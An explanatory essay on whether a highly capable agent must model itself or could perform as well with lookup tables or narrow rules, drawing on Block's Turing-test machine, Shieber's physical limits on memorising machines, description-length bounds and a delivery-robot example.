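# Must a highly capable agent model itself, or could a shallow system perform as well?

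## What counts as a self-model, and what counts as a shallow system

The agent-structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the inner workings of one. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, posed it in August 2019 in "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?", a post on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page lists follow-up posts as late as March 2026.

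Behaviour is which actions a system takes in which circumstances, and architecture is the parts and steps that produce those actions. Systems with different architectures can behave the same way. For example, two sorting programs can return the same ordered list even though one swaps neighbouring items and the other splits the list into pieces. On the usual picture, an agent's architecture includes a model of the world and a procedure that searches for actions whose predicted results match a goal. Garrabrant wanted to know whether good results are evidence that an agent has such a model and search procedure.

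The researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gave the question a stricter form in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes. Wentworth wanted a proof that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, each a separate subsystem that interacts with the rest through a narrow interface. Proving only that the system acts as if it had a model would not be enough. Results of this general type, called selection theorems, show that any system that passes a given performance test must have a given internal property.

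Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski argued in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent inside the world it acts on has to reason about itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change or work against each other. A chess program doesn't need to do this, because its hardware isn't part of the game. A machine that can run out of power seems different, because its own state affects what it can do. The narrower question is whether high capability forces such an agent to model itself, or whether stored responses and narrow rules could do as well. Whether a self-model brings conscious experience is a separate question.

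### A robot with a limited battery

A delivery robot has one parcel left and 400 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery. It can go on to the customer or turn back and recharge. The robot is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and that we judge by how well it reaches goals. Its policy is the complete rule that determines its next action from its history and goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) writes this as $\pi: h_t, \psi \mapsto a_t$, where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $\psi$ the goal and $a_t$ the action. A policy can be implemented in any way, so a printed list of instructions and a planning program can have the same policy.

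Regret is the shortfall between an agent's performance and the best possible performance on the same task. Suppose storms make delivery impossible on five days out of 100, so the best possible policy delivers the parcel on 95 days, and the robot delivers it on 76. Its regret is 19 percentage points. Richens and colleagues use a relative version, in which an agent with failure rate $\delta$ must have a chance of success at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Since 76 is 0.8 times 95, the robot meets that bound with $\delta = 0.2$.

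A world model is internal information sufficient to predict what follows from each possible action. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation to $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The robot would have a world model if it could estimate where each road would take it and how much charge it would have left. Some authors use a weaker definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the current state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and leave the effects of actions to later work.

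The robot also faces partial observability, meaning that its current observation does not reveal everything that matters for the decision. Its camera does not show whether the bridge two streets away is open, and its voltmeter gives only a rough idea of the remaining charge.

### From a table to a shared model

The simplest way to build the robot's policy is a lookup table, which stores a separate entry for each input and returns the stored output. One row might read: 60 per cent charge, four kilometres to go, light load, go on. Alfred Harwood's post *Ruling out lookup tables* offers a useful test. In a table one can point to a row and name the one input and the one output it stands for, and compressing the rows does not change that. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. It makes no mistakes,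 and they still find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. (Such a table also has to come from somewhere, and Garrabrant suspected that only an agent-like process could find a good one.)

Narrow rules cover more cases per line. The robot might turn back whenever the charge is under 30 per cent, recharge before any route with the big hill, and allow a quarter more energy in frost. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial-intelligence textbook. In that scheme, agents that follow condition-action rules rank below agents that add a simple internal model to the rules. Goal-based agents, which use a model to compare possible actions, rank above both. The example is a robot taxi that considers alternative routes until it finds one that reaches the passenger's destination on time.

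The delivery robot's model could be a single calculation that multiplies distance by consumption per kilometre to get the energy needed. At 50 Wh per kilometre, a six-kilometre trip takes 300 Wh, so the robot goes on. If a worn wheel bearing raises consumption to 70 Wh per kilometre, the robot with the model changes that one number, gets 420 Wh for the same trip, and turns back. The same change updates its decisions on every other route, including routes it has never driven. Without the model, every affected row of the table stays wrong until it is rewritten, and some of the rules in the set will fail while others still work by chance.

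A shallow system acts well by using stored responses or many narrow rules, with no compact model shared between them. A model's compactness can be measured by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it as a program in a fixed language.

Few systems are purely shallow or purely model-based. Harwood discusses a program that reduces a number to its remainder on division by ten and then looks up the square of that remainder in a short table. The reduction captures something real about the function, while the table only stores answers. Li and colleagues point to a neural network for the board game Othello that contains a model of the board but also relies on brittle heuristics. A system can also model some subjects deeply and treat others shallowly. A robot might have an excellent shared model of the streets and nothing about itself except a few rules on when to recharge. An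 agent with a rich world model but a shallow treatment of itself is the hard case for anyone who thinks capability requires self-modelling.

### Five things people call a self-model

A self-model is information inside an agent about its own body, abilities, behaviour, internal states or situation that the agent can use to predict or choose. An agent can have any one of these five kinds of information while lacking others.

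**The body and its actuators.** A model of the robot's body includes how much energy it uses per kilometre and how far it turns for a given motor command. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) separates a body model, which covers bodily state and dynamics and perhaps frequently used tools, from a model of identity and personal history. A trailer would count as part of the robot's body model while the robot is pulling it.

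**Abilities.** The robot might record that it completes nine in ten short routes but only one in three on ice. It can get these figures from a log of past deliveries, without any knowledge of its motors or wheels. Even a perfect model of its body would not be enough to determine what it can do, because success also depends on the streets and on its policy. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a design for software agents with an explicit self-model, which has separate fields for competence estimates, identity, uncertainty, current operational state and available tools. The agent queries the self-model before it acts and afterwards updates it only from evidence with a traceable source. This design separates the parts of a self-model unusually clearly, but a designer's decision to include one is not evidence that performance requires it.

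**Future behaviour.** Suppose the manufacturer has installed a safety rule that sends the robot home once its charge falls to 120 Wh. By the energy calculation above, 400 Wh is still plenty for a six-kilometre trip at 50 Wh per kilometre. But the robot will have used 280 Wh after 5.6 kilometres, and it will turn round 400 metres from the customer's door. The calculation is accurate about the robot's body but leaves out how the robot will behave. A planner that took the robot's own later choices into account would have recharged first.

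**Current internal states** are facts about the agent's memory and processing at this moment, such as how uncertain its position estimate is or how old its map is. *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a language-model agent that lacked this information. Separate software "compacted" the agent's memory by replacing the conversation so far with a summary. After one compaction, Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced any, and it said no. It described the summary in its memory accurately but said it was a briefing supplied at the start of the conversation. When Waites added one line of status data with a count of compactions, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly.

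This is a single demonstration, but it suggests that the missing input was the cause, since nothing else changed. It is arguable whether the corrected answer was introspection. Introspection is reporting on one's own internal states through a causal route from those states to the report, and here that route ran through outside software. Privileged access means knowing something about oneself better than an outside observer with the same behavioural data. The agent certainly lacked it, since anyone who read the status line could have given the same answer.

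**Self-location and situational awareness.** Suppose every robot in a fleet carries the same database, which lists unit 14 as having a faulty cell and losing charge at twice the normal rate. The entry helps unit 14 only if that robot also has the information that it is unit 14. *Taken out of context* (2023) calls this self-locating knowledge and borrows an example from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. Situational awareness is knowledge of what kind of system one is and what circumstances one is in, and the ability to act on that knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which a language model is told to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not.

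Definitions of situational awareness vary considerably. *Taken out of context* requires detailed technical knowledge of how developers train, test and deploy models of the same type. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels, from a system identifying itself as an AI to a system predicting its own behaviour, and so treats self-prediction as a form of situational awareness. Two papers can therefore both report "situational awareness" but have measured different things.

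The question "which system?" is harder to answer for a language model than for a robot with one chassis, because it has several reasonable answers. The system could be the weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), one running conversation, or the weights together with the tools and memory they act through. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models trained to adopt different answers made different choices. Those trained on the answer that includes tools and memory favoured tools in 39 to 92 per cent of responses about shaping a successor, compared with 2 to 15 per cent for the base models.

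### Three readings of "must"

It is not logically necessary for a capable agent to model itself, as long as "self-model" means something more than the contents of a lookup table. For any finite set of inputs, a table of the right answers reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. If the robot's instruments have finitely many readings and its working life has an end, some table matches the best possible policy. Even an impractical table is a counterexample to the claim that no possible system could perform as well without a self-model.

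The claim could instead be that a self-model is necessary under limits on memory, data and time. The robot has so many megabytes, a few months of deliveries to learn from, and a fraction of a second per decision. A counterexample would then have to fit on the robot, and a person or a training process would have to be able to find it. In a comment under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint describes an agent that starts with a plan and samples a batch of candidate world models. It scores each model by the objective one would use to train a world model, shifts the plan in the direction each model indicates, weighted by its score, and repeats the process. The agent never stores a best model of the world, yet Flint expects its plan to converge on the one an explicit model would have produced. This generally takes more computation. Flint thought the interesting result would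 be a proof that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. One could likewise ask whether the most efficient version has to contain a self-model.

On the empirical reading, the question is what training produces in practice. Training might fail to produce a self-model even when one would have been the most efficient solution. It might also produce one that the task didn't require, for instance because the training text contains many descriptions of AI systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect reward to produce self-models as well, because a system that used information about itself would earn more reward on many training tasks. Theorems about possible systems can't settle the empirical question, so answering it requires training systems and examining them.

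### Information in a system and information it uses

To look for a self-model, we first have to decide what would count as one. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties of an internal state. The state can carry information about something, that information can be useful for the agent's goals, it can be in a format that later processing could use, and later processing can actually use it. A state can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries information about the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. In the robot, an engineer might be able to work out the weight of the load to within a few grams from a log of motor currents, but if the route planner never reads the log, the robot does nothing with that information.

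The standard tool for finding information in a neural network is a probe, a simple function that researchers fit to the network's internal activity to test whether some variable can be recovered from it. A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use, and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but replacing that activity with activity from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

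Mathematical results usually concern the weaker property. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer could learn about an environment from the best policy for it. They make no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use".

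An observer who notes the lowest charge at which the robot will set out on trips of two, four and six kilometres can work out its consumption per kilometre from the differences. The observer could do the same if the robot ran on a lookup table, because the table would contain the same thresholds. So if extractable information is enough for a self-model, the table has one too, and a system can be both shallow and self-modelling. The more demanding standard is that the robot has an internal state that represents its consumption, and that changing this state from 50 to 70 changes what the robot does on every route where the difference matters.

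## Lookup tables: thought experiments and limits of size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a lookup table that could hold an hour's conversation as well as a person can. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, depends on a similar idea. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block wanted an example of a machine that would pass the test but that nobody would call intelligent after seeing how it worked.

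### Block's machine

The number of sentence sequences that someone could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers goes through all these sequences and keeps the ones in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies fit together, the programmers answer as a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then record the sequences on tape.

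When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up. Block also described a smaller version, in which the conversations form a tree and the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

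Both versions respond sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour, including jokes, sums and questions about what Aunt Bertha said ten minutes ago. Block still concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of for that exact conversation.

The machine would also talk convincingly about itself. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) notes that a program posing as Aunt Bertha has to be able to say how tall she is. The table would contain good answers to that and thousands of other personal questions. But the answers describe Aunt Bertha and don't depend on the condition of the tape or the search mechanism, so fluent self-description is weak evidence of a self-model.

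Block extended the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. If an agent's senses have limited precision, like a camera that records a grid of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of readings can occur in a given period. Programmers could in principle store an action for each sequence.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued that this is because of its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. For this to be right, a person must be able to do something in conversation that the machine can't. Two of the objections Block had already answered suggest what that might be. A table built last year has no sensible reply to a question about this week's news, and a table built for a one-hour conversation has no entries for the sixty-first minute.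 Block replied that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that people die and so also fail any test that goes on long enough.

These replies are reasonable if the question is what "intelligence" means, but they help much less in judging how well an agent performs. An agent in a changing world keeps meeting situations nobody anticipated, and a table without the right entries will do badly in them whether or not we call it intelligent.

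### Could the table exist?

Block considered the objection that the table is too large to exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour-long test contains 100 sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

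Block's main answer was that the machine's size doesn't matter. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. Writing on LessWrong many years later as NedBlock (2010), Block said that the machine is impossible and that this is fine because his point is conceptual.

In the 1981 paper, Block also left open whether some version of the machine might be physically possible. He argued that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, there may be no limit to the information that fits into a volume the size of a head. The programmers could save space by using the tree, restricting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitating a person who gets bored and misreads questions. Block accepted that such savings only postpone the explosion in size.

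Even for short conversations, a lookup table would be too large to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), calculated that a giant lookup table (GLUT) for conversations of twenty remarks, each of ten words from the 850 of Basic English, would need $850^{200}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{585}$, entries. McDermott allowed a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a few invented words and messages of up to 500 characters, and estimated more than $10^{367}$ possible messages for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is roughly $10^{-35}$ metres).

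Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used this kind of count to work out how long a memorising machine could keep going. Storing information on scales smaller than a Planck length would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. Shieber therefore allowed one bit per cubic Planck length. This gives the universe a capacity of less than $10^{184}$ bits, which Shieber rounded up to $10^{200}$ to be safe.

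English text carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before, so there are roughly $2^n$ plausible texts of $n$ characters. A memorising machine needs an entry for each of them. A store of $10^{200}$ bits therefore runs out at $n = \log_2 10^{200}$, or about 670 characters, which is 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the store would run out by 800 words.

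A judge holds only a few conversations, however, and a machine could easily store those. Shieber had to show that success in a few conversations is evidence about all the others. He drew on interactive proofs, a computer science method that uses random questions to establish a claim with a known chance of error. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does well in more than 75 per cent of $k$ randomly chosen ones is below $e^{-k/16}$. For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$. The questions must be unpredictable, because success on topics that the programmers expected is no evidence of a general ability.

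Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for the time signals take to travel through the machine. For a signal to reach the farthest entry and return before the test ends, the machine's radius can be at most 13.46 light-seconds, regardless of the size of the universe.

| Memorising machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
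| Radius of 13.46 light-seconds, allowing for signal time | 26.9 seconds |
| As large as the Earth, ignoring signal time | 25.2 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, allowing for signal time | 18.0 seconds |
| Radius of one mile, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The first three rows assume one bit per cubic Planck length. The 18-second figure uses a result from quantum gravity research that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold. As Shieber pointed out in 2007, this limit holds however finely matter divides, so it also rules out the tape in Block's head-sized volume. The times differ so little because each extra second of speech multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000.

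Block is concerned with what is logically possible and Shieber with what is physically possible, so their claims are compatible. But they disagree about what a test can show. Block considered adding to the definition of intelligence a requirement that the system avoid an exponential explosion. He argued that this would concede his point, because the requirement is about what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that it is about the inside, but argues that a long enough test can establish from outside that a system meets it.

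A table's size depends on the number of possible inputs, and in a narrow task a table can be practical. If the delivery robot distinguishes 100 levels of charge, 100 distances and 10 loads, it needs 100,000 rows. With one bit per row for "go on" or "turn back", the actions take up 12.5 kilobytes. Partial observability makes the table much larger. If the robot has to judge its remaining charge from its last ten voltmeter readings, each with 100 possible values, the readings alone have $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ combinations.

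### Where did the table come from?

A good table is also extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If someone fills in a table of 1,000 rows by tossing a coin to choose between two actions for each row, the chance that every row is right is about 1 in $10^{301}$. Yudkowsky therefore asks how any giant table came to contain the right entries. His post is about consciousness, but the same question applies to any skill.

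The obvious way to make a table that talks like a person is to take a detailed specification of a human brain, compute its response to every possible input, and record the results. Yudkowsky compares such a table to a mobile phone, which also produces intelligent speech that originates somewhere else. A philosopher might say instead that the table came from an enormous bin of random tables. Yudkowsky asks what picked it out, since the selection must now explain how such an improbable table was found. If the philosopher stipulates that it was picked by chance, the source of the intelligent speech is the philosopher, who had to know what a person would say in order to specify the right table.

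Block thought it important that the programmers finish their work before the judge begins, so that no signal from the judge reaches them. McDermott doubts that this makes a difference. Suppose actors improvise Aunt Bertha's replies while the judge types, so that the judge is clearly talking to the actors. Now suppose each actor prepares a reply to one of the possible next messages, so that the right reply is always ready one turn ahead. The actors could also work two turns ahead, or three, and so on until they had recorded the whole tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

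McDermott also describes a way to produce the table without actors. If scientists had a working computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind, software could convert it into a table, much as programmers store results in advance to save computing time. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever intelligence we credit to the model. This directly challenges Block's verdict, but the argument depends on the table having been made from such a model.

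The longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture allows for such histories. Under it, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. A giant table is therefore not a direct counterexample. One reader asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. The wasp fits the conjecture only if evolution counts as a search. Garrabrant was willing to count it, but suspected that evolution alone can't produce behaviour much beyond the wasp's.

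This argument doesn't show that an agent must contain a model of itself. Suppose engineers calculate the delivery robot's battery table from a precise model of its motors. The engineers have the model, and the robot performs well without it. This matters only when something changes, such as a wheel bearing wearing out, because the robot can't calculate a new table, though the engineers can. One could count the engineers and the robot as a single system that contains a model of one of its parts, but that is a much weaker claim than that the robot must model itself.

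The robot could also fill in its table by trial and error, without anyone having a model of the robot. It would need at least one trial for each row, which is feasible for 1,000 rows but not for $10^{20}$.

### How many correct answers rule out a table?

Shieber calculates an upper limit on the size of a table that could physically exist. In *Ruling out lookup tables*, Harwood works out how many correct answers an actual program has to give before we know that it is too small to be a table. Each correct answer requires another row in a table but adds nothing to the length of a program that computes the function.

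Suppose a table has $m$ entries, half of them inputs and half of them outputs. Some strings may appear more than once, so let $n_i$ be the number of times that string $i$ appears, with $\sum_i n_i = m$. To save space, the table can replace each string with a shorter codeword. If the codeword for string $i$ has $l_i$ bits, the total length of the table is

$$L = \sum_i n_i l_i .$$

The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. Any code that allows this satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

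$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1 .$$

One can think of this as a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and so on. The shortest table uses the whole budget, so we minimise $L$ subject to $\sum_i 2^{-l_i} = 1$. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives

$$n_i = \lambda \ln 2 \cdot 2^{-l_i}$$

for some constant $\lambda$. Summing both sides over $i$ gives $m = \lambda \ln 2$. Therefore $2^{-l_i} = n_i/m$, and the best codeword length is $l_i = \log_2(m/n_i)$. Strings that appear often get short codewords. The minimum length of the table is

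$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i} = m\,H(P),$$

where $P$ is the distribution with probabilities $p_i = n_i/m$, and $H(P) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (1/p_i)$ is its entropy, the average number of bits per entry.

For example, a table with four different inputs, where the output is "go on" for three and "turn back" for the fourth, has eight entries. The four inputs and "turn back" appear once each and need $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits apiece. "Go on" appears three times and needs $\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.4$ bits each time, for a total of about 19.2 bits. A real table would be longer, since this total leaves out the instructions for searching it and for turning codewords back into strings.

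Harwood applies the bound to a program of $10^6$ bits that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. We choose the test inputs so that no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. Each of the table's $m$ entries then needs $\log_2 m$ bits, so the table fits into the program only if $m \log_2 m \le 10^6$. The largest such $m$ is about 63,000, and half of those entries are outputs. After about 31,500 distinct correct answers, we can be sure the program is not a table.

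Ruling out a table takes twice as many correct answers if the table doesn't have to store its inputs. If the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program can go straight to row 5 when it receives a 5, so only the outputs take up space. With $k$ different outputs, the minimum length is $k \log_2 k$, and it takes about 63,000 correct answers to rule out a table.

The change is much larger for an agent with few actions. If the delivery robot continues and turns back equally often, each output takes one bit, and a million rows take $10^6$ bits. If it continues nine times out of ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits per row.

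| What a table of $10^6$ bits has to store | Correct answers needed to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs, all different | about 31,500 |
| Outputs only, all different | about 63,000 |
| Inputs, and two equally common actions | about 53,500 |
| Two equally common actions only | about 1,000,000 |
| Two actions only, one of them chosen 90 per cent of the time | about 2,100,000 |

The threshold also rises with the size of the program. If the inputs and outputs are all different, a program of $10^{12}$ bits, or 125 gigabytes, would have to give about 14 billion correct answers before we could rule out a table. We also have to know the program's length to use the bound. Even a program that is too short to be a table might compute a different function from the one we have in mind, if the two agree on every input we tried.

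### Programs that are partly tables

Several readers objected that almost all real programs mix tables with computation, as the program for squaring remainders does. One reader also asked about a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible answer.

McDermott shows how easily a conversational table turns into such a mixture. Suppose the judge types, "My name is Pradeep", and says that a question about the name will follow. A pure table needs a separate copy of everything after this message for every possible name. A program with one memory slot for the name needs only one copy. McDermott argues that techniques like this are ordinary programming. Anyone who shrank the table to a practical size this way would have to solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence, and we could no longer dismiss the result as a trivial program.

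Harwood accepts that some cases are mixed but thinks the distinction is still useful. A program much smaller than the table must capture some pattern in the function, even if it also looks some things up. To rule out a table at any point in the program, one would have to count only the different outputs. For an agent with two actions, that table would have two entries, and almost any program has room for it.

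Another reader argued that whether a program is a table rarely matters, because we need to know which algorithm it uses to predict its behaviour. Harwood replied that two programs with identical test results can behave differently on new inputs, and that we can predict the difference if, for example, one of them is a table. I think both are right about different questions. If a program isn't a table, it contains some shared structure, but we have to look further to find out whether any of that structure represents the agent.

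### What happens when the environment grows

A theorem about policies in growing environments rules out tables without any limit on the program's size. Its setting is similar to the one that Richens and colleagues used. There is a sequence of finite environments, each of which contains the previous one, and each environment has a finite set of goals. A starting condition is a starting state together with a goal. The performance of a policy $\pi$ in environment $n$ is the sum of its chances of success over all starting conditions $C_n$:

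$$V_n(\pi) = \sum_{c \in C_n} \Pr(\text{success} \mid c, \pi).$$

The theorem measures how robust a policy is by how fast $V_n(\pi)$ grows as $n$ increases.

A table here is a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus a default action $d$ for everything else. Each input contains the goal and the whole history so far, so it includes the starting condition. A finite list can cover only some finite number $K$ of starting conditions. From any other starting condition, the policy never finds a matching entry and takes the default action at every step. Therefore

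$$V_n(\text{table}) \le K + V_n(\text{always } d).$$

Since $K$ stays fixed as the environment grows, the table's performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the same action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy is therefore not a table.

For example, suppose a robot has to return to a depot at the south-west corner of a grid of streets, and it can only drive west or south. In town $n$ it can start up to $n$ blocks east and $n$ blocks north of the depot, which gives $(n+1)^2$ starting points. Always driving west works from $n+1$ of them, and so does always driving south. A table that covers every starting point in town 10 succeeds from all 121. If the robot uses the same table in town 100, and always drives west from starting points the table doesn't cover, it succeeds from 211 of 10,201. A robot that drives west until it reaches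 the depot's avenue and then turns south succeeds from every starting point in both towns.

The theorem also shows something about the structure of a policy that beats the constant policies and runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and takes the action assigned to the state where it stops.

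If the policy isn't a table, there must be at least two actions that it takes on infinitely many inputs each. Otherwise we could list all the exceptions in a finite table and make the remaining action the default. Among infinitely many inputs, some are longer than the number of states. While reading one of these, the automaton has to return to a state that it has already visited, so it goes round a loop on the way to its action. The automaton therefore has at least two distinct loops that lead to different actions. (There is an exception. If the automaton ends up going round a single ring of states whatever it reads, both actions can lie on the same loop.)

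In the driving example, one loop repeats "west" until the robot reaches the depot's avenue, and another then repeats "south". These loops allow a fixed number of states to handle a journey of any length. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack of memory.

The theorem applies only if the town grows without limit. A large enough table can match the best possible policy in any single finite town, and a real robot works in a finite town. The loops are also a modest structure, because they show that the policy treats many different histories alike but don't have to predict the effects of any action.

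Limits on size, or an environment that keeps growing, rule out a pure lookup table but not a shallow system built from narrow rules. A robot's rule "turn back when the charge is under 30 per cent" fits into a few hundred bits and applies to histories of any length. It uses a reading from the robot's own battery, but it doesn't estimate the robot's consumption, abilities or later choices. These arguments therefore don't yet show that the robot needs a self-model. They would show this only if a shared model of the robot took less space than the rules it replaced, or generalised better to new cases.

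## Does compression favour a model of oneself?

A shared model that saves space can also help an agent learn, because a short hypothesis that fits enough examples will probably fit new cases too. If a self-model shortens what an agent has to learn, the agent may need fewer examples to learn it.

### Why short hypotheses generalise

Suppose the delivery robot has to learn which trips it can complete. A hypothesis is a program that answers "go on" or "turn back" for every possible trip, and its error is the chance that it gets a new trip wrong. The robot has $m$ example trips with the right answers, drawn independently from the same distribution as its future trips, and it picks a hypothesis that gets all of them right.

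The danger is that a bad hypothesis, with an error above $\varepsilon$, fits the examples by luck. The chance of this for any one bad hypothesis is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are only $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits, so there are at most $2^b$ hypotheses of that length. The chance that any bad one fits is therefore at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the robot needs no more than

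$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(b \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. This is the Occam bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a 100-bit hypothesis that fits 1,479 examples has an error of at most 5 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. Each further bit adds about 14 examples.

*Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987) showed that it is enough for a learner to quickly find a hypothesis nearly as short as the shortest one. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) explains that this helps because, for some kinds of hypothesis, finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Blumer et al. let the hypothesis grow to $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $\ell$ is the length of the true rule, $m$ is the number of examples, $c \ge 1$ and $\alpha < 1$. The hypothesis can therefore grow, but more slowly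 than the data. A lookup table grows too fast because it gains a row with every example. Even at one bit per row, each new row raises the number of examples the bound requires by 14.

The proof uses only the fact that short hypotheses are few. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) illustrates this by numbering all possible rules and letting the learner use only those numbered $p^{p^p}$, where $p$ is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long, but because there are so few of them, one that fits the data will probably generalise.

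The small set also has to contain a good hypothesis, and nobody would expect one among those serial numbers. Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that length is a convenient way to choose the set, because a learner can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until one fits. They don't think this convenience makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than guessing when its performance is averaged equally over all possible functions. A preference for short hypotheses helps only if the world has regularities that the learner's language can express briefly.

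### Description length as a guide to prediction

The Occam bound covers hypotheses that fit every example, but real data contain noise and exceptions. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, handles these by adding two lengths. According to *An Efficient Search Strategy for Aggregation and Discretization of Attributes* (2014), the best model is the one that gives the shortest encoding of the model and the data together:

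$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

$L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A more detailed hypothesis increases $L(H)$, so it is worth having only if it reduces $L(D \mid H)$ by more.

Ray Solomonoff's prior for general prediction favours short programs, giving each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. To predict what comes next, one takes all the programs that reproduce the data so far and adds up the weights of those that output each continuation. The idealised agent AIXI uses this prior to predict the results of its actions.

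Michael Timothy Bennett points out in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters the number of errors in predicting a sequence by at most a constant, but it can affect how well an agent performs when it has to act.

The shortest description can also be wrong when the data are unusual. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a fair coin that happens to produce a long run of zeros. Minimum description length selects the hypothesis that the coin always gives zero, while someone with a strong enough prior belief that the coin was fair would still correctly conclude that it was.

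### Bounds for large language models

Large language models have billions of parameters, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that description length explains generalisation. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds are usually vacuous for such models, meaning they guarantee nothing useful. Newer bounds avoid this by measuring how far a trained model can be compressed.

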